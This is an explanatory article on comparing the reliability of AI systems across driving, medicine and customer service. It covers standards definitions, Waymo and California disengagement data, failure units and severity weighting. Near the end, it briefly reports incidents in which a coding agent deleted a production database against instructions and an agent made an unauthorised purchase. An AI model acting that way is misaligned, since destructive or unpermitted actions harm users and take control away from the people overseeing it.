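# Comparing the reliability of AI systems across domains without standard metrics or benchmarks

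## What reliability means for an AI system

The reliability of an AI system is how dependably it does its intended job under stated conditions, over a stated period or number of uses. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and rail have worked with this idea for decades, mostly within their own industries. AI systems now do jobs in many industries, and the people who buy or regulate them often want to compare them, but there is no agreed scale for doing so yet.

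A hypothetical city government is considering three AI systems. The maker of a self-driving shuttle reports one human takeover per 10,000 miles. The maker of a diagnostic model reports that it read 94% of a set of chest scans correctly. The vendor of a customer-service system for the parking office reports that it completed 85% of a set of test conversations. The city can't rank the three systems from these figures, partly because the units differ but mainly because no one has settled what each figure counts. A takeover may reflect a cautious safety driver rather than an error by the shuttle. A radiologist may catch the diagnostic model's wrong readings before they matter, and some of the uncompleted conversations may have ended with the system properly passing the caller to a clerk.

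Driving, medicine and customer service are *domains*, or fields of use, each with its own tasks, users, rules and consequences of error. A *metric* is a formula that turns observed behaviour into a number. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. The parking system is an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions over several steps through tools, here the register of fines and the payments database. A *scaffold* is the software that gives the model inside an agent its tools, memory and instructions. A reliability figure applies to the model and scaffold together, since the same model may behave differently in another scaffold. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists its use of one scaffold per benchmark as one of its limitations.

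People often use "reliability" to mean any of four narrower properties. *Consistency* is the degree to which repeated runs of the same task give the same result. *Robustness* is how well performance holds up when the wording, tools or environment change. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the observed success rate. For example, a calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates successes from failures.

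### The definitions in use

Much of the official vocabulary comes from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies that run a joint committee on AI. Their *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for technical specification TS 25570, collects several of the existing definitions, which do not agree with one another.

ISO/IEC TS 5723 gives the engineering definition of reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time interval and in given conditions. Engineers express this as the probability R(t) that no failure occurs between the start of operation and time t. For a system used for separate tasks, the number of uses can replace the time. If each use fails independently with probability q, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. A system that is right 99% of the time then has about a 37% chance of completing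 100 uses without a failure.

ISO/IEC's outline accompanying the proposal, also titled *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, gives an example of such a claim from a bank. A business-rule engine had passed extensive system and user testing before anyone measured its reliability. When developers set a goal of an 85% chance of running 24 hours without a failure, their model indicated 45 more potential failures, which they then had to find and fix.

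ISO/IEC 22989, the committee's standard on AI terminology, defines reliability much more loosely, as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". This definition doesn't specify a time interval or conditions, and it doesn't mention failure. A later clause is stricter, and describes a system that delivers its predictions, recommendations and decisions "consistently correctly" while in operation.

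The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, divides reliability into maturity (roughly, freedom from faults in normal use), availability (being up when needed), fault tolerance (continuing to work despite a fault), recoverability (returning to a working state after a fault) and robustness. The draft second edition, which the European standards body CEN published as *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), replaces maturity with "faultlessness". Neither version combines these properties into a single score, so if two systems are each better on some of them, whoever compares the systems has to decide how much an hour of downtime weighs against a wrong answer.

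Psychometrics, the science of mental and educational testing, uses the word differently. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines the reliability of test scores as their consistency across occasions, editions of the test, or raters. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) defines it more generally as the extent to which observed scores are consistent over replications of a measurement procedure. Reliability here is a property of the score, so a pupil who can't spell and fails every sitting of a spelling test by the same margin has a very reliable score. A repeatable score may also fail to measure the right thing. EBSCO, a reference publisher, says in an introduction to testing that a test can be reliable without being valid.

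*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies this meaning to AI. It counts a measurement of a model's dispositions as reliable if the same model gets similar estimates across repeated sessions, paraphrased prompts, random seeds, tool configurations and time. Testers usually attribute a small change in a human pupil's score to the test, but with a model it is harder to tell whether the change comes from the test or the model. If a model answers the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, the difference may be measurement error, or it may be inconsistent behaviour that a buyer needs to know about.

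### Does a wrong answer count?

The definitions differ most directly on whether reliability includes correctness. ISO/IEC excludes it in the proposal for TS 25570. Under that proposal, reliability assessment uses a system's failure logs to estimate failure-free operation over a period, and does not establish whether an output is factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust. The US standards institute NIST includes correctness. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from a risk framework now under revision, quotes the TS 5723 definition and then describes reliability as "a goal for overall correctness of AI system operation" in expected use. ISO/IEC 22989 also includes correctness, in its "consistently correctly" clause.

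Robustness has the same problem. The proposers of TS 25570 exclude it from the assessment, yet they also plan to develop reliability as ISO/IEC 25059 lists it, with robustness as one of the parts. They note that other projects of the committee already deal with the robustness of neural networks, which explains the division of labour but still leaves one word with two meanings. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 puts correctness under a separate heading, functional suitability, and gives safety its own heading. But CEN's text defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its level of functional correctness under any circumstances, so a tester scoring reliability under that standard has to measure correctness anyway.

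The TS 25570 outline is also internally inconsistent. ISO/IEC repeats that the assessment does not determine correctness, then gives the example of an agent that reads people's email and calendars and proposes client meetings. The agent sometimes picks the wrong participants or calendar entries and proposes overlapping or otherwise incorrect meetings, which the outline classes as a reliability failure.

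Read charitably, the proposers may see reliability assessment as only the statistical step, in which somebody else decides which events were failures and the assessor estimates how often such events will recur. A wrongly scheduled meeting would then count if the system's owner had declared it a failure. This reading probably makes the text defensible, but two assessors who follow the same procedure on the same system could still report very different reliability, because one received a list of crashes and the other a list of crashes and mistakes. The specification was still a working draft in May 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026), so the committee has time to resolve this.

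### Why learned systems strain the engineering definition

The TS 5723 definition is the most useful of these to a buyer because it gives a probability that someone can check. But it assumes that observers can recognise a failure, that they know roughly what demands the system will meet, and that the operating conditions have limits. Rabanser and colleagues argue that failures, demands and operating conditions are all currently ill-defined for agents built on language models.

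Failure is hard to define for an AI system because no complete specification of correct behavior exists. A tester can check a payroll program against written rules, but nobody can write down the right reply to every message that a parking office receives. An agent may also reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, or produce something that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule. Sometimes the result is wrong even though every component seems to have worked. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who accepts it and makes the wrong repair. CEN's draft includes a note that systems using machine learning do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances, so few people expect such systems to operate "without failure".

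Outputs can also vary between runs. ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* gives this as one reason why AI needs a separate quality model. Language models usually choose each next word with some element of chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Some variation remains even when the temperature is zero, and Rabanser and colleagues point to rounding effects in computer arithmetic and changes in how many requests a server is handling at once. Randomness alone does not rule out a definition of reliability based on probability, since hardware also fails at random. However, it means that one successful rerun does not show that a developer has fixed a fault.

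Open-ended inputs make a failure rate hard to interpret, because the rate is an average over some mix of demands, and an agent that may meet any web page, tool or instruction has no fixed mix. To isolate this effect, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, make the deliberately unrealistic assumption that a system had a perfect reliability score on a good dataset before release. They conclude that it can still become unreliable, because its surroundings change in ways that nobody can fully anticipate. A well-trained system may cope with changes that leave the right answers the same, as when a hospital buys a scanner that produces slightly different images. Changes to the right answers themselves, as when a city introduces a new class of parking permit, are more dangerous because the rules that the system learned no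 longer hold.

Updates can also affect reliability. The second sample case in ISO/IEC's outline is a product, perhaps for financial trading or live betting, that buys forecasts from an outside model and always uses its newest version. The forecasts have improved over time, but some past updates stopped the system from producing output in the required form, and engineers had to repair the product each time. The outline treats this as a quality or adaptability issue for the model's provider and as a reliability failure for the product. Updates also make past performance less informative, since a year of failure-free use is weaker evidence about a model that the supplier replaced last week.

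Researchers disagree on whether to apply the classical approach to reliability to AI systems. Rabanser and colleagues argue that applying the classical formula to agents now would require assumptions that do not hold. Until the formal theory is further developed, they measure consistency, robustness, predictability (calibration and discrimination together) and safety instead. They point out that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects. Pan and colleagues would keep the classical approach but reinterpret its terms, so that retraining counts as a repair and engineers measure use in miles, task-hours or tool calls. The better choice seems to depend on the system. The operator of a shuttle on one fixed route can specify its operating conditions quite fully, so the classical definition works about as well as it does for other machines. For a general assistant with a web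 browser, the objections of Rabanser and colleagues are hard to overcome.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do, and developers usually report it as average accuracy on a benchmark. Reliability is whether users can depend on the system to do it. In the plain-language companion essay *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare an agent to a coworker. When people call a coworker reliable, they mean that the coworker is usually right, but also that the coworker doesn't get the same thing right today and wrong tomorrow, copes when conditions are poor, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix.

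Average accuracy shows little about an agent's reliability. An agent with 60% accuracy may succeed every time on six tasks in ten and fail every time on the other four, or it may have a 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. In the first case, an operator can find the tasks the agent fails and not assign them to it.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a capable enough system would be reliable anyway at the limit of perfect accuracy, since a system that is always right is also always consistent, but they reply that current models are far from that limit on realistic agent tasks. In the essay, they put the point at which the nature of the failures would stop mattering for high-stakes autonomous work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. They also concede that consistency is not always welcome, for instance in a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas each time,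 and leave users to weight or drop dimensions to suit the application.

How far capability and reliability can be separated depends on how reliability is defined. Rabanser and colleagues tie accuracy to how often a system fails and reliability to how it fails, and they built their metrics so that a gain in accuracy does not automatically raise the reliability score. Under their measure of outcome consistency, an agent that fails a task on all five runs is as consistent as one that succeeds on all five. Under TS 5723, by contrast, reliability is a matter of how often the system fails. If an agent improves from 90% to 99% accuracy and its failures are independent, its chance of completing 20 tasks in a row without a failure rises from about 12% to about 82%. That is a very large gain in reliability in the engineering sense, but the agent's calibration may not have changed. Flehmig and colleagues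 go further and, for want of a standard metric, use the task success rate as their measure of reliability.

The main finding of Rabanser and colleagues is that 15 models released over 24 months showed only small gains in reliability while accuracy rose substantially. This is good evidence that steadiness and self-knowledge lag behind skill on the two benchmarks they used. The chance of failure-free operation very likely rose along with accuracy, and the finding does not show otherwise.

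### What a reliability claim needs

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and documented evidence.

Pan and colleagues define failure to include bad processes as well as bad results, such as policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. They even count a correct answer as a failure of reasoning if the reasoning behind it was invalid. A system that notices a gap in its own reasoning and declines to answer, or calls in a human, has behaved reliably. A benchmark that rewards only completed tasks would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure. The rule about reasoning is hard to apply because, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may be a rationalisation composed after the fact.

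The operating conditions cover the intended users, the expected range of inputs, assumptions about the tools, and any foreseeable drift or attack. The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it is valid only for a limited time. When someone changes the model, the prompt, a tool or a policy, earlier results may no longer apply, and engineers need to retest whatever the change affected.

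Pan and colleagues' study of self-driving cars in California supplies each part of the scheme. The intended function is autonomous driving on public roads under the state's rules for test vehicles. The conditions are California roads between December 2017 and November 2019, for vehicles from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. A failure is a disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode, and a crash is a separate kind of event. The evidence is the reports the state required and the miles driven. Waymo's rate was 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or about one per 12,000 miles. Pan and colleagues note that this rate leaves out cases where a car behaves dangerously but nobody takes over.

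The city's three vendors have supplied much less information. The shuttle figure comes with a rough definition of failure but no details of the roads or weather, so the city can't compare it with even Waymo's figure, let alone the other two vendors' figures. The diagnostic figure comes without details of the hospitals, scanners and patients behind the scans. For the parking agent, nobody has said whether handing a caller to a clerk counts as a failure.

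### One log, several verdicts

Suppose the city tries out the parking agent for a week. Staff send it ten kinds of refund request, once each per round for ten rounds, or 100 requests in total. The service never goes down and every reply arrives in the proper format. On nine kinds of request, the agent pays the right amount every time. On the tenth, a refund for a fine the driver paid twice, it pays the wrong amount in all ten rounds.

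| Definition | What it picks out in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| TS 5723, with any wrong refund as a failure | 10 failures in 100 requests | Unreliable |
| TS 5723, with only outages and malformed replies as failures | No failures | Reliable |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Consistent behaviour on all ten kinds, intended results on nine | Unreliable for double payments |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Full availability, a fault on one kind, no information on recovery or robustness | No overall verdict |
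| Psychometrics | A score of nine out of ten in every round | A reliable score, at least across repeats |

If the agent instead makes its one mistake per round on a different kind of request each time, then over the week it gets every kind right nine times and wrong once. Accuracy is still 90%, and the engineering count is still 10 failures in 100. The score is also still nine out of ten in every round, so a psychometrician who looks only at total scores would find no difference. But the agent is less consistent on individual requests.

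The parking office would quickly notice the difference between the two agents. With the first agent, it can send double payments to a clerk, since the agent handled every other kind of request in the trial without error. The second agent's failures are not limited to one kind of request, so the office cannot avoid them this way. However, the first agent's success rate depends on which requests come in. Suppose a fault in the payment system charges thousands of drivers twice, and double payments rise from a tenth of all requests to half. If both agents perform as they did in the trial and the office has not yet rerouted double payments, the first agent's success rate falls from 90% to 50%, while the second agent's stays at 90%.

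## Defining failures, their severity and the unit they are counted in

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use, or *exposure*. Road-safety researchers count crashes per mile driven, aviation engineers count catastrophic failures per flight hour, doctors count missed cases and false alarms per patient, and developers of software agents count failed tasks per attempt. In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) define a failure as any deviation from expected performance, which is broad enough to cover all four. But they acknowledge that the working definition is specific to each domain, and a road regulator, a hospital and a software customer do expect quite different things.

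### What counts as a failure in four domains

Driving has the best public data, but the number of failures still depends heavily on how a failure is defined. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires operators of self-driving cars to report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, estimates that 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Data on human drivers come mostly from police reports, and few people report minor scratches to the police.

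The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, tried to correct for this mismatch. Its researchers read written accounts of crashes involving automated vehicles and decided whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. In *Rise of the machines*, they judged that 22% of the crashes met or might have met this test, so the choice of definition alone changes the count by a factor of more than four. Under the police-reportable definition, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* bases the Waymo rate on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles.

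Waymo publishes its own rates for more serious outcomes, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. These are its figures through March 2026, after 220.6 million driverless miles:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo vehicle | 0.06 | 1.11 | −95% |
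| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but on injury crashes IIHS found almost the same reduction, 81%. The two analyses look much less alike when they count different things. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both could be right, since a car may avoid hurting people more successfully than it avoids minor bumps. (The analyses also cover different years, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.)

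The human benchmark also involves a judgement. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, the unadjusted benchmark would be about 2.66 crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be about 73% rather than 82%. Waymo's rate would still be lower, and the airbag figures show a similar gap without this adjustment. Comparing one operator with another is harder. *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (Axios, 2026) reports IIHS's argument that fragmented US data on autonomous vehicles makes it difficult to compare crash rates accurately.

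Aviation includes severity in its definition of failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator, the FAA, which sorts risks into tiers with explicit probabilities and sets a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A fault that the crew handles without danger doesn't count towards this target. The target is a design goal, whereas the Waymo rates are observations. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to accumulate a billion hours, so nobody can confirm the target by observing a single aircraft.

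A diagnostic system can miss a disease or raise a false alarm, and a single accuracy figure counts both errors together. The model that the city in the earlier example is considering read 94% of chest scans correctly. If the test set had 1,000 scans, 20 of which showed disease, the model made 60 errors. All 60 might be false alarms, or 40 might be false alarms and 20 missed cases, in which case the model detected none of the scans that showed disease.

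Doctors usually divide missed cases by the number of patients who have the disease, and false alarms by the number who don't. Dividing by all patients is useful for planning a clinic's workload, but the result depends on how common the disease is. A model that misses a tenth of cases will miss 2 in every 1,000 patients if 2% of them have the disease, and 20 in every 1,000 if 20% do. The number of failures also depends on whether they are counted by scan or by patient. If a patient has two scans and the model spots the tumour only on the second, it has failed on one scan, but whether that counts as a failure for the patient depends on how long they waited for the second scan.

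Failures of software agents are usually counted per attempted task, but the failure rate depends on what counts as an attempt. An agent that fails twice to issue a refund and succeeds on the third try has failed two of three attempts but completed the task. Failures can also be counted per tool call. If each call independently fails 1% of the time, and a task needs 20 calls that must all work, about 18% of tasks fail. None of these rates distinguishes a harmless formatting error from a deleted file, which is one of Rabanser and colleagues' main criticisms of average success rates.

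Mishra and colleagues apply the classical measures of failure rate and mean time between failures to system status data from platforms such as OpenAI. Status pages record service interruptions, so a model that gave wrong answers all month without going down would have a perfect record.

### Converting between units

An agent that fails 1% of its tasks fails on average once every five hours if it does 20 tasks an hour, but once every 100 days if it does one task a day. Failures per hour equal the probability of failure per task multiplied by the number of tasks per hour, so a per-task failure rate can't be converted to an hourly one without knowing the workload.

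The same applies to the city's three systems. Suppose the shuttle covers 120 miles a day, the diagnostic model reads 50 scans and the parking agent handles 200 conversations. If the vendors' figures are right, the city should expect a shuttle takeover about every 83 days, three wrong readings a day and 30 uncompleted conversations a day. If the agent handled only 10 conversations a day, it would leave 1.5 uncompleted on average, fewer than the diagnostic model's three wrong readings, although neither system had changed.

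IEC 61508, an engineering standard for electronic safety systems in many industries, handles this problem with two scales. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. For a function needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the SIL 4 band is an average probability of dangerous failure between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per demand. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the band is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The scales roughly agree at one demand a year, because a 10⁻⁴ chance of failure spread over a year's 8,760 hours is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

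A failure probability can be very misleading without its unit. Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 requirement as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵, without saying whether this is per demand or per hour. This limit would be somewhat stricter than the standard requires if it were per demand, but if it were per hour, it would be a thousand times looser than the SIL 4 ceiling and only enough for SIL 1.

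Even a correct conversion may not produce a fair comparison. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, or 47 fewer, which implies that about three occurred. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, Waymo's 220.6 million miles take about 11 million hours, so the rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about 270 times the aviation target of 10⁻⁹. At 10 mph the ratio would be half as large, and dividing by passenger-hours would change it again, since an airliner carries many more people than a taxi. More importantly, the two figures cover different events, because Waymo's count includes crashes that other drivers caused, while the aviation target is for catastrophic errors alone.

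Conversion also assumes that failures rise in proportion to use, which is not always true. A faulty tool probably causes failures in proportion to how often it is called. But if an agent reads a price list that goes out of date every night, the problem arises once a day no matter how many customers write in, and the number of wrong answers depends on how quickly somebody notices. The best unit of exposure is likely the one that the failures scale with, and an agent with several kinds of failure may need several units.

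### Disengagements in California

Pan and colleagues' study of self-driving tests in California illustrates how much exposure matters even within one domain. Between December 2017 and November 2019, the four companies in the study reported their mileage and 479 disengagements (exits from autonomous mode) to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly slope (β) | Standard error, allowing for extra variation |
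|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and Pony AI the fewest, but Waymo had the lowest rate per mile and Zoox the highest. The rates imply that Waymo drove about 2.7 million miles over the two years and Zoox fewer than 100,000, so Waymo had far more opportunities to disengage.

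To estimate whether each company was improving, Pan and colleagues fitted a Poisson model, the standard starting point for counts of events. For a given company and month t, it is

N ~ Poisson(x · exp(α + βt)),

where N is the number of disengagements and x is the number of miles driven. The expression exp(α + βt) is the rate per mile. Each month the rate changes by a factor of exp(β), so a negative β means improvement. For Cruise, exp(β) is 0.930, a fall of 7% a month. Because x is in the model, a company doesn't appear to get worse merely by driving more.

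A Poisson model assumes that events occur independently at the given rate, which makes the variance of the count equal to its mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so chance alone should typically move the monthly count by about three, the square root of nine. The actual counts varied more. Pan and colleagues compared the variation in each company's counts with what the model predicts. For each month, they squared the gap between the observed and expected counts and divided by the expected count. They then added up the monthly values and divided by the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters). The result, φ, should be close to 1 if the Poisson assumption holds. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI.

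The usual correction is to multiply the standard error by the square root of φ. This raises Waymo's standard error from 0.011 to 0.016 and leaves its slope at −0.021, so the slope goes from 1.9 standard errors below zero to only 1.3. Pan and colleagues conclude that, for Waymo, it is more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress. The slopes for Cruise and Pony AI remain clearly negative.

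The Waymo result is inconclusive. Even without the correction, the evidence of improvement was borderline, because the slope fell just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The corrected estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about 5% a month, which would cut the rate by roughly 70% over two years, to a rise of about 1% a month, so it doesn't show that Waymo failed to improve.

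The correction also widens the uncertainty without explaining the source of the extra variation. Pan and colleagues mention clustered months and changes in the fleet and the mix of routes. Their monthly totals hide differences between individual cars. Min, Hong and colleagues had modelled the cars separately in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) and found improvement at some of the companies. The data limit how fine such an analysis can be, because the daily mileage is just the monthly mileage divided by the number of days in the month, according to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which describes the repository that distributes the data.

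The ranking by rate is also somewhat uncertain. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) warns that manufacturers may interpret disengagements differently and that some companies' reports may therefore be incomplete. Zoox's rate is seven times Waymo's, but the records don't show how much of the difference comes from the software, the roads or how the companies report disengagements.

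### California's new reporting rules

California has since stopped requiring companies to file disengagement reports. The rules it adopted on April 28, 2026 instead require them to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some provisions took effect at once, and the DMV is phasing in others.

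California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV made the change because it had concluded that disengagement reports did not provide meaningful safety insights, since companies had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the old rule more narrowly, as covering deactivations that followed a detected failure or that safety required. Since the regulator and the legislature's briefing differ on what the old definition covered, companies probably did not all apply it in the same way.

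The new rules define a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the driving system from "reliably performing" its part of the driving task. Companies must report a failure when a test driver takes over in response. This removes many precautionary takeovers from the count, but companies must now decide which takeovers followed a system failure, and "reliably" leaves some room for argument. A car that misjudges a cyclist while every part works as designed may not have malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, though the definition also covers degraded performance.

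The rule on hard braking needs much less judgement. A test vehicle in autonomous mode has a reportable braking event if it slows by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Two companies can apply this rule the same way using their own vehicle data. But the count will include cases where braking hard was right, such as when a child runs into the road.

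An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, so a person has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. Companies must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, so their reports will include some information about severity. They must also state whether several of their cars stopped at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on the roads because the traffic signals had gone out. One cause can thus produce a cluster of events, whereas the basic Poisson model assumes that events are independent. The California State Assembly briefing also counts as immobilisations the incidents in 2023 when activists disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Whether those were failures of the cars depends on whether the cars are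 supposed to cope with hostile pedestrians.

The new rules do improve how exposure is recorded. Companies previously filed disengagement reports only for vehicles under a testing permit, but they must now report miles, system failures and immobilisations for vehicles with testing or deployment permits. In the adopted text, however, California DMV asks applicants for a driverless testing permit to report the miles each car drove before the application, but only the system failures from the year before it. Dividing those failures by those miles would understate the failure rate of a company with several years of testing, unless the mileage form separates the years.

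### How human reviewers change the count

Min and colleagues explain that either a warning from the system or the test driver's own judgement can trigger a disengagement. Because a disengagement depends on the driver as well as the car, Pan and colleagues call it a "human-gated surrogate".

The same thing happens wherever a person checks a system's work. Suppose that the parking agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 50 of them wrong, and that a clerk reviews each one before payment. The clerk stops 40 of the wrong refunds and also blocks 19 correct ones by mistake. Three failure rates now seem reasonable:

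- The agent's proposals were wrong 5% of the time.
- The clerk intervened 5.9% of the time, which is the closest equivalent to a disengagement rate.
- Of the 941 refunds the city paid, 10 were wrong, or about 1.1%.

The last rate is the one that matters to the city's accounts, but it measures the agent and clerk together. If the city drops the review because only 1.1% of payments are wrong, the error rate goes back to 5%. The rate can also rise without any change to the agent, for example if the clerk has to check twice as many refunds in the same time. A vendor who quotes a rate from reviewed use therefore has to describe the review as part of the operating conditions.

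In medicine, the reviewer's judgement may not be independent of the system. Mishra and colleagues note that a radiology system's errors can worsen human decisions. A radiologist who trusts a model may overlook a tumour that the model also missed. Multiplying the model's miss rate by the radiologist's usual miss rate would then underestimate how often both miss a tumour.

Pan and colleagues recommend measuring the review itself. For agents, they would count severe actions that nobody detected and unnecessary overrides, and measure the delay before detection and the time people spend confirming actions. In the refund example, this means reporting the 10 missed errors and the 19 mistaken blocks separately. This makes the comparison longer, but the city can then see whether good results come from the agent or from the clerk who reviews its work.

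### Weighting failures by severity

Once people have settled what to count, they still have to decide how bad each failure is. Waymo and the FAA both handle this by keeping levels of severity apart, each with its own rate or target. The alternative is to combine frequency and severity into one number. Both Pan and colleagues and Rabanser and colleagues use the classical formula

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

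that is, the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of the violations that occur.

In the Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues list constraints, such as not exposing personal data or carrying out destructive operations. A language model checks each task for violations and grades them as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A task with several violations gets the weight of the worst one. The safety score is 1 minus the risk, so an agent that never violates a constraint scores 1.

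Suppose agent A commits low-severity violations in 10% of its tasks, and agent B commits high-severity violations in 2.5%. If low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25 and high-severity ones a weight of 1, A's risk is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 and B's is 0.025 × 1 = 0.025, so both get a safety score of 0.975. They tie only because the weights make one high-severity violation count as much as four low-severity ones. If high-severity violations had a weight of 4, B's risk would rise to 0.10 and its score would fall to 0.90. If they had a weight of 0.5, B would score higher than A. Further testing cannot settle which weight is right, because the choice is a judgement about how much harm people will tolerate.

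The published weights seem too close together for many real uses. If a low-severity violation is a reply that reveals slightly too much about a booking, and a high-severity one is a deleted customer database, very few businesses would accept one deletion to avoid four such replies. Also, because only the worst violation in each task counts, an agent that breaks five serious rules in one task scores the same as an agent that breaks one.

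Rabanser and colleagues partly address this problem. They keep safety out of their overall reliability average, because averaging it with other properties would obscure rare but severe harm, and they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. Under their own weights, this agent has a safety score of 0.99, better than agent A's 0.975. Part of the problem remains because the safety score is itself an average over mild and catastrophic events.

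This matters more for agents than for many older systems because, as Pan and colleagues point out, the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, with mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. The average severity then depends mainly on events so rare that a test may not include any. (The next section covers how much testing it takes to rule out such events.) Pan and colleagues also advise against pooling crashes with disengagements without an explicit model of severity. If a report gives only a combined score, readers cannot recover the separate rates and apply their own weights.

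### Incident reports without exposure

Much of what people know about failures of AI agents comes from individual incidents. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a production database against instructions, an OpenAI agent that made an unauthorised purchase, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. Pan and colleagues add an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. These incidents prove that a kind of failure can happen, and often show how it happens, but its frequency is unknown because no one has recorded how many tasks the systems completed over the same period.

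The number of published incidents is roughly the failure rate times the exposure times the share of failures that somebody reports. If incidents involving an agent double in a year, the agent may have become less reliable, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in it. If one vendor's agent has 30 known incidents in 3 million tasks and another's has three in 30,000, the first agent's incident rate per task is one tenth of the second's.

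The share of failures that people report can be small and uneven. In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority described a series of emergency calls about driverless cars blocking traffic. It thought the calls probably covered only a fraction of the actual stops, because most of the reported stops happened late at night, when few people were there to see them, and because many people wouldn't think to call an emergency line. People likely report a much smaller share of errors that look plausible, such as a wrong refund that seems reasonable.

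Even mandatory reports can lack a denominator. Companies have reported to NHTSA 1,352 autonomous vehicle crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the Assembly's briefing. These numbers mainly reflect where the cars operate, as the briefing also notes. Nobody can tell from them where the cars are safest without knowing the miles driven in each state.

Incident data can be more useful for estimating severity than failure rates, because severity estimates depend less on knowing exposure. Of the 218 injury crashes that companies have reported to NHTSA since 2021, 183 involved minor injuries and seven involved serious ones. These figures give an estimate of how severe an injury crash tends to be, which is the second factor in the risk formula. The estimate works because companies are required to report these crashes. News stories about chatbots and agents are a much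 worse basis for estimating severity, because the press is more likely to cover a deleted database than a badly formatted reply.

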